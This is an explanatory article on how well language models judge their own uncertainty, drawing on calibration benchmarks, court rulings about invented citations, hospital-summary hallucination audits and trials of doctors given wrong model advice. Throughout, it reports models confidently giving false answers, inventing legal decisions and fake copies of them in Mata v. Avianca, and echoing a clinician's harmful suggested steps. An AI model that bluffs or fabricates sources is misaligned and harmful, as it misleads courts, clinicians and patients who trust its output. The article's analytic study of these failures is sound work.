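Agreement worked best by far, but it requires a hundred extra answers. The probability of the final answer probably did badly because the model had already written out its reasoning. As Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, once the reasoning has named option C, the letter C becomes very likely whether or not the reasoning was sound, just as "ney" was almost certain after "The capital of Australia is Syd".

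Chatbot training tends to make word probabilities less reliable, as it did for GPT-4. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and chatbot versions of six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions. Chatbot training raised accuracy by about 4 points but raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.13 on average, and formatting the questions as a conversation added another 0.03.

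Users can usually judge a model's confidence only by the tone of its reply, which these figures don't measure. A model might write "The meeting took place on 12 March" in a certain tone, then state 40% confidence if someone asks. Michael and colleagues excluded 54 replies in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe", because they had not planned a way to score them. Studies that ask for a number therefore show whether a model can give a useful warning on request. They don't refute Schneier and Sanders's complaint that models don't give one unasked.

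### Guessing when someone will die

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law-school admission test, where accuracy was 58.6%. On science questions and reading comprehension, where they scored higher, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

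Logic puzzles and science questions differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a test that varies only difficulty. The model is given a person's sex and current age and predicts their age at death. It also gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables provide the correct probability.

If an 80-year-old man has a 10% chance of dying at each age he reaches, his chance of dying at 80 is 10%, at 81 it is 9% (0.9 × 10%), and at 82 it is 8.1% (0.9 × 0.9 × 10%). A model that guesses he will die at 81, give or take a year, should state the sum of these, 27.1%, as its confidence.

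| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (hardest) | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years (easiest) | 80.5% | 92.0% |

This is the hard-easy effect that psychologists find in people. But the average combines types of model that differed greatly in calibration. The five models marketed as reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models. Claude Haiku 3, the worst, averaged 79.8% confidence although its guesses had, on average, a 53.0% chance of being right, and its confidence hardly changed with the margin. The two groups were almost equally good at guessing the age, so the reasoning models' advantage was in judging how likely their guesses were to be right.

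The internists in the 2013 study adjusted their confidence to difficulty even less than the average model did. Between their easier and harder cases, accuracy fell by about 50 points and confidence by only 8, if we read their ratings as percentages. Between LifeEval's easiest and hardest questions, the models' accuracy fell by 82 points and their confidence by 46. But difficulty was harder for the doctors to judge, because LifeEval's questions state the margin, whereas a patient with a rare disease may look like a patient with a common one.

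Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy, as it was for the imaginary doctor who could not always tell hard cases from easy ones. But on LifeEval, the difficulty is stated in the question. The chat models could identify a one-year margin as narrow but failed to calculate how narrow. More calculation before answering might fix this. The reasoning models' results fit that explanation, although those models may differ from the chat models in other ways.

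### A contest with one volunteer

*Confidence Bench*, by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), tests models on 200 unpublished four-option questions and includes a human score. The questions are divided equally into four groups. One group requires picturing how objects move, such as a marble in a mug with a hole in it, and another requires exact arithmetic. A third asks for a particular word from a well-known book. The fourth asks for facts that are almost impossible to know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times and stated their confidence.

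Someone who guesses at random and states 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models in the test. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for first at 0.103, just ahead of the human score of 0.105.

The human score comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The gap is also only 0.002, and one extra mistake at 80% confidence would add 0.003 to a score over 200 questions, enough to reverse the order.

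The Brier score also rewards accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right more often than the volunteer, 82.7% of the time compared with 70.5%. We can partly separate the two by asking what each would have scored by stating their own average accuracy on every question, as System X does. Gemini would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143, so varying its confidence improved its score by 28%. The volunteer would have scored 0.208, so varying confidence improved the volunteer's score by about half. By this measure, the volunteer was better at knowing which answers to doubt. (The volunteer's accuracy may have been lower than 70.5%, because the paper's figures for the four equal groups average 66%. That would make the improvement slightly larger.)

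Two other results show that a model's doubt is hard to interpret. On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25% confidence, the correct figure for guessing, but they were right much more often than that. They may have picked up clues in the options, as models did in the exam about the imaginary Glianorex. Most refusals to name a word from a book concerned copyright rather than ignorance, but the researchers scored them as random guesses at 25% confidence, as if the models were in doubt.

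### The same answer under another name

A model's confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed chatbot models a question and a possible answer, then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They presented the same answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and kept everything else the same.

All six models were more confident in answers presented as their own. The average difference was 16 points when the researchers measured the probability of the word "true", 18 points when the model stated a percentage, and 27 points when it chose a label from "very low" to "very high". The difference varied widely between models. When models chose labels, it was 46 points for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 but less than 3 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

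The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's reply, including options it would not have chosen. The extra confidence therefore came from where the text appeared in the conversation, not from any work the model had done on the answer. An expert who is attached to a first idea, by contrast, at least had a reason for it.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence, which lowered expected calibration error in all their comparisons. But three of every four options they showed were wrong, so almost any change that lowered confidence overall would have reduced the error. In ordinary use, these models answered about 58% to 83% of such questions correctly, so the same change could make a model underconfident in correct answers.

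### When the questions become unfamiliar

Confidence is most useful on questions where the model is likely to fail. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it still works on those questions. The study looked at medical systems that look up documents only when the model seems unsure, which saves time if the model is unsure about the right questions. The main model was Qwen2.5-32B.

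| Questions | Right without documents | Change with documents | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 72.2% | +2.4 points | 0.781 |
| Broader health and biology | 80.8% | −1.4 points | 0.891 |
| Specialist medicine | 14.8% | +11.2 points | 0.506 |

Documents helped most on the specialist questions, but confidence did not identify which answers needed help. The researchers tested five confidence measures on a sample of these questions. Even agreement among repeated answers, the best measure in Zollo and colleagues' comparison, had an AUROC of only 0.522. This was because the model kept giving the same wrong answer, as models had on the M-ARC medical questions. The paper calls this a calibration failure, but AUROC measures discrimination.

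Part of the drop was unavoidable. The specialist questions had ten options, so a model that could reliably answer 5.3% of them and guessed the rest would get 14.8% right (5.3% + 94.7% × 0.1). About 64% of its right answers would be lucky guesses, and no measure of confidence can distinguish these from wrong guesses. Even if the model were more confident in every reliable answer than in any guess, its AUROC would be only about 0.68 (0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.5).

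The five newer models that She and colleagues also tested got 30.5% to 57.5% of the specialist questions right, so luck is a smaller problem for them. The AUROC of their stated confidence on those questions ranged from 0.408 to 0.614. For Qwen3.7-Plus, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.5, it was between 0.81 and 0.87 on the licensing exam but between 0.53 and 0.62 on the specialist questions. She and colleagues report this pattern in all five models, but the AUROCs for Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were already close to chance on the licensing exam. DeepSeek-V4-Pro missed only 8 of the 200 exam questions, too few to judge its confidence on wrong answers.

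AUROC compares answers within one test, so it can't detect whether a model's confidence drops equally for all answers when the questions get harder. Such a model would get 0.5 on the specialist questions, but its lower confidence would still be a good reason to call a specialist. Detecting this drop also requires measuring average confidence.

The results in *CALIBER* provide a rough estimate. Finlay and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems to state their confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. For the first figure, the reward was highest when it matched the share of several attempts at the problem that succeeded. The second had to match whether the particular answer was right. Both rewards used a squared penalty like the Brier score's. The researchers then tested the models on subjects they had not used in this training. The results for the 30-billion-parameter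 model, using the second confidence figure, were:

| Test | Right after training | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 82% | 0.137 → 0.022 | 0.609 → 0.797 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 58% | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 57% | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 5% | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 |

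Training on mathematics also brought the model's confidence on trivia closer to its accuracy, so some of what it learned was general. On SimpleQA, an ECE of 0.399 with 5% accuracy implies that the model stated about 45% confidence on average. That is much less than the roughly 92% it stated before training, but a user would still expect almost half the answers to be right. The internists were off by about 58 points on their harder cases, so human experts can also have large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

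Finlay and colleagues also trained a version that was rewarded for right answers but not for accurate confidence. On SimpleQA, it was right 5% of the time and stated about 99% confidence, with an AUROC of 0.506. This is more direct evidence than Kalai and colleagues had that the choice of reward affects how much doubt a model expresses. It doesn't quite confirm their account, in which models are rewarded for guessing, because the reward here didn't depend on stated confidence and the model gained nothing by exaggerating it.

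### Changing a judgment when new facts arrive

Medical schools use the script concordance test to measure how well candidates handle uncertainty without having them give a percentage. The candidate reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, then learns a new fact and rates how much it changes the likelihood of the diagnosis. For example, a man has chest pain, and the doctor is considering a heart attack. Pressing on his chest makes the pain worse. The candidate decides whether this makes a heart attack much less likely, a little less likely, no more or less likely, or more likely.

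Such questions often have no single right answer. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes scoring candidates by how closely they agree with a panel of experts. Typically, the panel's most popular rating earns a full point and the others earn partial credit in proportion to how many experts chose them. If six of ten experts choose "a little less likely", three choose "no change" and one chooses "much less likely", those ratings earn 1, 3/6 and 1/6 of a point. A candidate who overreacts to the new fact by choosing "much less likely" loses most of the credit, even though the direction is right.

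McCoy and colleagues gave this kind of test to language models in a 2025 study in NEJM AI. The test had 750 questions from ten international collections, according to PCMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*. The models did better than medical students but worse than residents (doctors in specialist training) and attending physicians (fully qualified specialists), as Pittman reports in *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician*. AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes this to overconfidence. McCoy adds in ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* that advanced models often gave too much weight to trivial details and failed to change their conclusions when the facts changed. Some training meant to make models more helpful made the overconfidence worse.

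More reasoning did not reliably help. The preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* reports that o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, did worse than GPT-4o on script concordance, although it usually did better on other medical tests. On LifeEval, by contrast, the reasoning models were much better calibrated. A model can calculate the answers on LifeEval, whereas script concordance requires a sense of how much weight doctors give to a fact, which may depend more on experience than on calculation.

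This is some of the best evidence that qualified doctors handle uncertainty better than models, but the scoring favours the doctors. The reference answers come from experienced clinicians, so other experienced clinicians are likely to agree with them even where the whole profession is wrong. Doctors in the studies that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed became more confident after receiving information with no diagnostic value. If most of a panel makes that mistake, a model that correctly ignores the information will lose points. Scoring against known outcomes, such as what the patient turned out to have, would show whose judgments were closer to the truth. The models McCoy and colleagues tested are also old, and on M-ARC newer models caught up with physicians within a year.

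### How often current models decline to answer

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tests whether models admit ignorance. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* originally had 6,000 questions on subjects including law, health, business and software. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and a refusal scores zero. The net score runs from −100 to 100. At the launch in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Scores have risen quickly since:

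| Date | Model with the best net score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 |
| Version 1.1, from October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |

The last score is from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which dropped questions that had become too easy. This change lowered most models' scores.

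Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

A model's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, including those it declined to answer. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 the highest accuracy, 57%, but a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of only 20. The model must therefore have answered 37% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate was 37/43, or 86%, which means it usually answered even when it didn't know.

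On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. A low rate is not enough by itself, because a model that refuses every question has a rate of zero. In September, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%, but ranked far below the top models on net score.

From the published figures we can work out roughly how two leading models on version 1.1 divided their answers:

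| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Partial or no answer | 37% | 10% |
| Net score, 1 point lost per error | 54 | 46 |
| Net score, 3 points lost per error | 45 | 2 |

(Carbon's percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.) Claude Fable 5.1 gets more questions right, but it also gives more than four times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, which suits someone who wants an answer only when the model is at least 75% sure, it would do hardly better than a model that refused every question. Current models therefore have no single tendency to bluff, since two of the best, released within months of each other, behave very differently when they don't know the answer.

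These figures don't show whether Carbon refuses the questions it would get wrong. To find out, someone would have to make it answer the questions it refused. Kalai and colleagues did something close to this when they told GPT-5-mini to guess on SimpleQA. If its other answers stayed the same, it got only about 9% of the forced guesses right, compared with 43% of the questions it had chosen to answer, so it had mostly refused questions it would have got wrong.

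## Court and hospital records, and trials of people checking models

The harm from a model's wrong answer depends partly on whether the person who asked for it notices the error. Court and hospital records contain mistakes that people missed at first. In several recent trials, researchers gave doctors bad advice from a model to see whether they would follow it.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments, and chatbots sometimes invent such decisions. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of rulings in which a court dealt with invented material. By 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184 rulings, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

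Many of the 2,184 rulings did not punish a lawyer. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a ruling if the court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, and occasionally if the use of AI was only alleged. In 885 of the American rulings, the person at fault was arguing their own case. Another 587 involved lawyers, and Vaquill found a professional sanction recorded for 116 of those.

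American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026. The whole database has lately grown more steadily, by about five entries a day. It had 712 rulings in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,455 on 17 May 2026, and the rate has been about the same since. Charlotin adds older rulings when he learns of them, so these figures are only a rough guide to how often courts find invented material.

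The best-known case is Mata v. Avianca, in which a man sued an airline in New York over a personal injury. When the airline asked the judge to dismiss the claim, the man's lawyers used ChatGPT to look for decisions that supported his case, because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", and contained invented quotations.

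When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, Mata's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written the copies too, and they contained more false citations. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name ChatGPT had put on an invented decision. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, mainly because of what they did after the citations were questioned.

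The lawyers' check failed because they questioned the same model that had invented the decisions. A search in any official collection of cases would have shown that the decisions didn't exist. Questioning the source also failed with Henry, the patient who said he had been married for four months. When someone asked how he could have four children, he invented an adoption.

Later courts have also reacted to how lawyers behave once someone finds the error. In February 2026 an appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. Among the American cases involving lawyers that Vaquill found, the median figure is $3,000 and the largest is $110,204, although such figures can include the other side's legal fees. The largest comes from an Oregon case, Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, in which someone had deleted the invented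 decisions from a document but left in the statements of law they were supposed to support. The court called this a cover-up.

### Citation errors by lawyers and by models

Lawyers made citation errors long before chatbots existed, such as copying a page number wrongly, misquoting a judge or citing a real case for more than it decided. Charlotin's database doesn't include these errors, so it can't show whether lawyers who use AI make more citation errors overall than those who don't.

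The two kinds of error call for different checks. If a lawyer gets the year or page wrong, a colleague can usually still find the case and correct the reference, but noticing that the lawyer overstated what a case decided requires reading it. An invented case is in one way the easiest of these errors to catch, because a search for it finds nothing. But a reader who assumes that every cited case exists won't search. That assumption was reasonable when a person had written the document, because few lawyers would make up a whole decision, with judges and quotations.

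A search is not enough to check a document written by a model, though. Charlotin's entry for Mata lists seven misrepresentations of case law as well as the invented decisions. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), one American state's amended court rules require filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Checking that an authority is accurately cited takes much longer than checking that it exists.

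Legal research tools that look up real documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that UNC Law Library cites. In April 2026 another appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a tool from Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw. Vaquill found that about 30 to 40 of the American entries for lawyers name a tool made for the profession, while about 57 name ChatGPT or another GPT model. Most entries don't identify the tool. If legal research tools mainly cite real cases, more of their mistakes will be misdescriptions of those cases, which a quick search can't catch.

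Some lawyers and judges may check only a sample of a document's citations, which is much more likely to turn up an invented one if the document contains many. If a clerk looks up 5 of 30 citations, the chance of finding at least one invented citation is about 70% when 6 are invented and 17% when only one is. The database therefore probably overrepresents documents with many invented cases, like the one in Mata, and underrepresents those with only one.

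### Invented details in hospital records

Hospitals now use models to summarise patients' records, which can run to hundreds of notes. A 2026 preprint by Bodanki and colleagues evaluated one such tool, Epic IP Insights, in a group of seven hospitals. Epic makes software for medical records. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that the study covered 706 summaries of 445 hospital visits.

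The researchers built an AI system that splits each summary into single facts and flags those it classifies as hallucinations. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on 5 more, where it agreed with physicians on 97% of 295 facts. In the other 671 summaries, it flagged 11.8% of the 40,452 facts.

The 12% in the headline is the share of facts that the detector flagged, not the share of summaries or patients. An average summary contained about 60 facts, and the detector flagged about 7 of them. Unless the flagged facts were concentrated in a few summaries, most summaries contained at least one, rather than one summary in eight.

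The true rate could be somewhat different, because the detector disagreed with the physicians on 3% of the facts in the comparison. If the same pattern held in the other summaries, the true rate would be about 9% if every disagreement was a false alarm and about 15% if every one was a miss. The comparison also covered only five summaries, which is very few for judging a detector. The percentage also doesn't measure seriousness, since a wrong date for an old X-ray would count as much as an invented allergy.

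Yesil Science also criticises the tool for using only 5.8% of the available notes on average. This is less clearly a fault, because hospital notes repeat one another and a doctor writing a summary may not read them all either. The tool's inconsistency is more concerning. When the researchers compared an original summary with a regenerated version in 385 pairs, only 38% of the pairs had the same meaning. Two doctors who open the same patient's record could therefore read different accounts of the illness.

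In a ten-week pilot at a Stanford hospital, doctors received draft hospital summaries overnight and could use, edit or ignore them. They reported made-up content at a rate of 2%, factual mistakes at 20% and missing information at 25%, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The gap between 2% and 12% doesn't show that Stanford's tool is better, because the Stanford figures depend on what 11 busy doctors noticed and reported, whereas the detector examined every fact. The researchers may also have defined made-up content differently.

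*How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, an article in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a study of 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York. Junior doctors changed a smaller share of the text in AI-written summaries than in those written by physicians. But senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts, so better drafts probably don't explain the lighter editing. The junior doctors may have trusted the AI text because it was polished. That would be an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without sufficient checking.

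### What the records leave out

The number of errors in a record depends on three quantities:

recorded errors = number of uses × errors per use × share of errors caught

Courts can record the same number of documents with invented cases even when the share of documents containing them differs widely. If lawyers filed 40,000 documents written with AI in a year, 2% contained an invented case and courts caught half of those, courts would record 400. They would also record 400 if lawyers filed 4 million, 0.1% contained an invented case and courts caught a tenth of those, but a document in the first set is twenty times as likely to contain one. The rise in court rulings on invented cases since 2024 could therefore come from more use of AI, worse checking by lawyers or better checking by courts, even if models became more accurate during this time.

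Nobody knows how many court documents lawyers write with AI. For hospitals, the white paper *Activated Not Audited* (IdemLabs, 2026) puts the use of Epic's chart summaries at over 16 million a month. If one summary in 10,000 contained a dangerous mistake, over 1,600 summaries a month would contain one.

People probably catch a much larger share of AI errors in court than in hospitals. In court, the opposing lawyer gains by finding a false citation. Nobody gains in the same way from finding an error in a hospital summary, and a patient with an invented diagnosis in their notes may never see it. This may be part of the reason the most famous AI errors come from courts.

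Trials avoid some of these problems. Researchers who plant the errors themselves know how many there are and can compare doctors who receive bad advice with those who receive good advice.

### A disease that does not exist

Researchers at Lille University Hospital in France tested whether doctors would accept an invented disease. They secretly instructed a language model to suggest "neurocadmiumatosis" as the most likely diagnosis for a patient. The name sounds like a build-up of the metal cadmium in the brain. Forty-one doctors, some at the hospital and others online, used the model to help them interpret brain scans.

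The study, *Hallucination by proxy in LLM-assisted differential diagnosis*, found that 18 of the doctors (44%) put the disease on their own list of possible diagnoses. The Japanese journalist 山下 (Yamashita, 2026), in *AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用 見抜けた医師との差は？*, reports how this varied with training in neuroradiology, the specialty that interprets brain scans:

| Training in neuroradiology | Doctors | Accepted the invented disease |
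|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 26 | 18 (69%) |
| More than 6 months | 15 | 0 |
| All | 41 | 18 (44%) |

Of all 41 doctors, 44% believed the model. The article's headline mistakenly gives this figure as the share of trainees. Among doctors with little training in the specialty, more than two thirds believed the model.

The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance. But the more experienced group had only 15 doctors, so a result of zero doesn't show that specialists never make this mistake. If the true rate among them were 18%, all 15 would reject the disease about one time in 20.

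Of the 18 doctors who accepted the invented disease, neurocadmiumatosis, 15 kept the correct diagnosis in first place and ranked neurocadmiumatosis second or third. Their median confidence in it was 37%, compared with 80% in their first choice. Doctors' accuracy rose from 52% before using the model to 61% afterward, and those who accepted the invented disease improved about as much as those who rejected it.

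So the model helped the doctors on average but added a false diagnosis to many of their lists. Even a third-place diagnosis can do harm if the doctor orders a test to rule it out, or if a colleague later finds it in the notes. These doctors were less sure of the invented disease than of their first choice, but their median confidence in it was still 37%, which is far too high for a disease that doesn't exist.

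The study has no comparison group of doctors who heard about neurocadmiumatosis from a person. A junior doctor might accept an unfamiliar disease just as readily from a senior colleague, and would usually be right to, because colleagues seldom make up diseases. The doctors may therefore have trusted a language model by following a rule that is sensible for people but doesn't work for models.

### What wrong advice costs

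In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a trial to measure how much wrong advice from ChatGPT affects doctors' diagnoses. They ran it in Pakistan between June and August 2025, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each diagnosed six fictional patients and could choose to consult GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

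The researchers randomly divided the physicians into two groups. The first received correct suggestions on all six cases. For the second, the researchers put serious errors into the suggestions on three of the cases. The second group averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the first, according to a newsletter by Patel. The difference is 11.6 points, but Patel gives the effect as 14 points, presumably after a statistical adjustment. The second group was also about 18 points less likely to put the right diagnosis first.

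Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, describe this as a loss of 14 to 18 points of accuracy from incorrect advice. The number averages over all six cases, half of which had correct suggestions. Suppose the whole 14-point loss came from the three altered cases, and only from the 70% of physicians who consulted the model. The loss for a physician who read a wrong suggestion would then be

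14 / (0.5 × 0.7) = 40 points

By the same reasoning, the loss would be much smaller for a model that is usually right. If a model gave wrong advice on 10% of cases and 70% of physicians consulted it, the average loss would be 0.1 × 0.7 × 40, or about 3 points. Correct advice on the other cases could easily make up for that. Every physician in the trial had access to the model, so the trial measured how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than with right advice, but it can't show whether using AI helps or hurts overall.

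The researchers also chose which cases would come with a wrong suggestion. In ordinary use, a model probably makes more of its mistakes on hard or unusual cases. Doctors are less able to notice a wrong suggestion on such a case, but they might have been wrong without it, so it would lower their accuracy less.

The course on AI did not prevent the loss. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. The physicians still had the difficult task of judging each suggestion on its merits, and a warning that a model is sometimes wrong doesn't help a doctor decide whether it is wrong about a particular patient.

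### When the model reads the doctor's answer first

In another trial, doctors received a model's own advice, without planted errors, and did better on average. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a customised version of GPT-4 with 70 American doctors. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, gave a final diagnosis and recommended next steps. The final analysis included 254 cases.

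In one group, 27 physicians saw the model's opinion before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians answered first, then pasted the case and their answers into the model. They could revise their answers after reading its reply. The score for physicians without AI came from the second group's original answers.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then saw the model's opinion | 82% |
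| Physicians who saw the model's opinion first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The differences among the last three rows are small enough to be due to chance. Part of the rise from 75% to 82% may come from getting a second try at the case, since some physicians might have corrected themselves without help. After using the model, the physicians who answered first improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

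While the trial was running, the researcher who supervised the sessions noticed that the model's supposedly independent opinions often resembled the physicians' answers. The team then examined 58 of the cases, 29 from each group, covering the same patients. They counted how often the model's opinion included everything that a physician had listed:

| | Model answered first | Model answered second |
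|---|---|---|
| All three diagnoses repeated | 3% | 48% |
| All next steps repeated | 24% | 52% |

When the model answered first, it had seen no physician's answers, so for that column the researchers used answers that physicians in the other group had given for the same patients, as the earlier preprint *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) describes. The 3% (1 case in 29) is therefore how often the model would happen to list all three diagnoses by itself. When it had read the physician's list, it listed all three in 14 of 29 cases.

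The model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's input, but the physicians had pasted their answers in together with the case. A language model calculates each new word from all the text before it, so the physician's diagnoses could influence its analysis from the first word. A human colleague could at least have read the case before looking at the answers.

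If the physician's diagnoses were good, the model was right to include them, but the physician may take the overlap as confirmation. In the group that answered first, 97% of physicians agreed that seeing the model's recommendations made them more confident in their own diagnoses. A physician has good reason to be more confident when a colleague who examined the patient separately agrees, but little reason when the model is largely repeating what it has read.

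Everett and colleagues looked for this effect only after noticing it, and in a small sample, so it needed a proper test. Much of the same team published one in March 2026, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026). They gave 61 published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine to eight models, some at several levels of reasoning effort. The models answered alone and after reading a clinician's opinion. One version of the opinion included the right diagnosis in its list, while another left it out and recommended steps that an inexperienced doctor might take, some of them harmful.

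A good list made every model more likely to include the right diagnosis, by 20 points on average, though the models may have simply copied it. A misleading list lowered the rate by 5 points on average, with large differences between models:

| Model | Change in how often it included the right diagnosis | Additional harmful steps repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 points | 34.2% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | −10.4 points | 15.5% |
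| GPT-5 with more reasoning | −1.7 to −4.4 points | 4.5% to 6.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.7 to +0.2 points | up to 0.5% |

The last column shows how many more of the clinician's harmful steps the model recommended after reading them than it had alone. GPT-4o was the most easily misled, so Everett and colleagues' results with a GPT-4 system probably exaggerate how much the best current models would copy a doctor. But more reasoning didn't always reduce the effect of a misleading list. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell by 2 to 5 points at every reasoning setting.

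Some of these cases may also have been in the newer models' training data, because the journal had published them with their solutions. A model that can recall the answer is probably less likely to follow a misleading doctor, but it wouldn't have that advantage with a new patient.

### Why people misjudge where a model will fail

People usually judge whether to trust an adviser by what they have seen the adviser do. As Mitchell warned, this is less safe with models than with people, and a small calculation shows how large the mistake can be.

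Suppose half of all accountants are strong and get 95% of questions right on both income tax and inheritance tax. The other half are weak and get 60% right on both. You don't know which type yours is, so you would expect 78% accuracy. You then ask ten questions about income tax, and your accountant gets them all right. A strong accountant would do this 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and a weak one only 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). You can therefore be 99% sure that yours is strong, and you would expect about 95% accuracy on inheritance tax too.

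Now suppose you ask a model the same ten questions. It is also equally likely to be strong or weak at each subject, but its skills at the two are unrelated. Ten right answers about income tax are no evidence of its skill at inheritance tax, where you should still expect 78%. If you reason as you did about the accountant, you will expect 95% and be overconfident by 17 points. More right answers about income tax will only make you more certain of that wrong estimate.

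Real models are not this extreme, since models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. The model in Everett and colleagues' trial was good at diagnosis in general, so the physicians were right to take it seriously. But the 2023 study of knowledge workers found that how hard a task looks is a poor guide to whether a model can do it. Someone who has watched a model solve a hard problem may therefore miss its mistake on an easy one by not checking the answer.

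People are not very good at predicting other people's failures either, as the chess players' guesses about their peers showed. But they have a good deal of other information about human experts, such as qualifications, job titles and a colleague's hesitation, while with a model they mostly have the text.

Fluent text can mislead because people usually write clearly about things they understand. A student who hasn't read the book tends to write a vague essay, but a model can write equally well about a real disease and an invented one. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that his team saw models give fluent recommendations for patients unlike any in the models' training data, with the same confidence score as for textbook cases.

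In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had people evaluate answers from several chatbots in three rounds. The evaluators often confused separate qualities of an answer, such as correctness and relevance. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on the surface of the text and accepted well-written answers that were wrong. But the researchers changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so harder material may not be the only reason.

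Expert knowledge helps readers find a model's errors, but they can still miss some. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists questioned a model about papers they had written themselves. They noticed wrong and incomplete answers without help. When the researchers gave them a list of 20 types of error, they also seemed to find subtle hallucinations and faulty citations that they had overlooked, though a second look might have helped even without the list. A doctor reading a summary of a stranger's medical history has a much harder job, because the doctor knows less about the patient's history than the scientists knew about their own papers.

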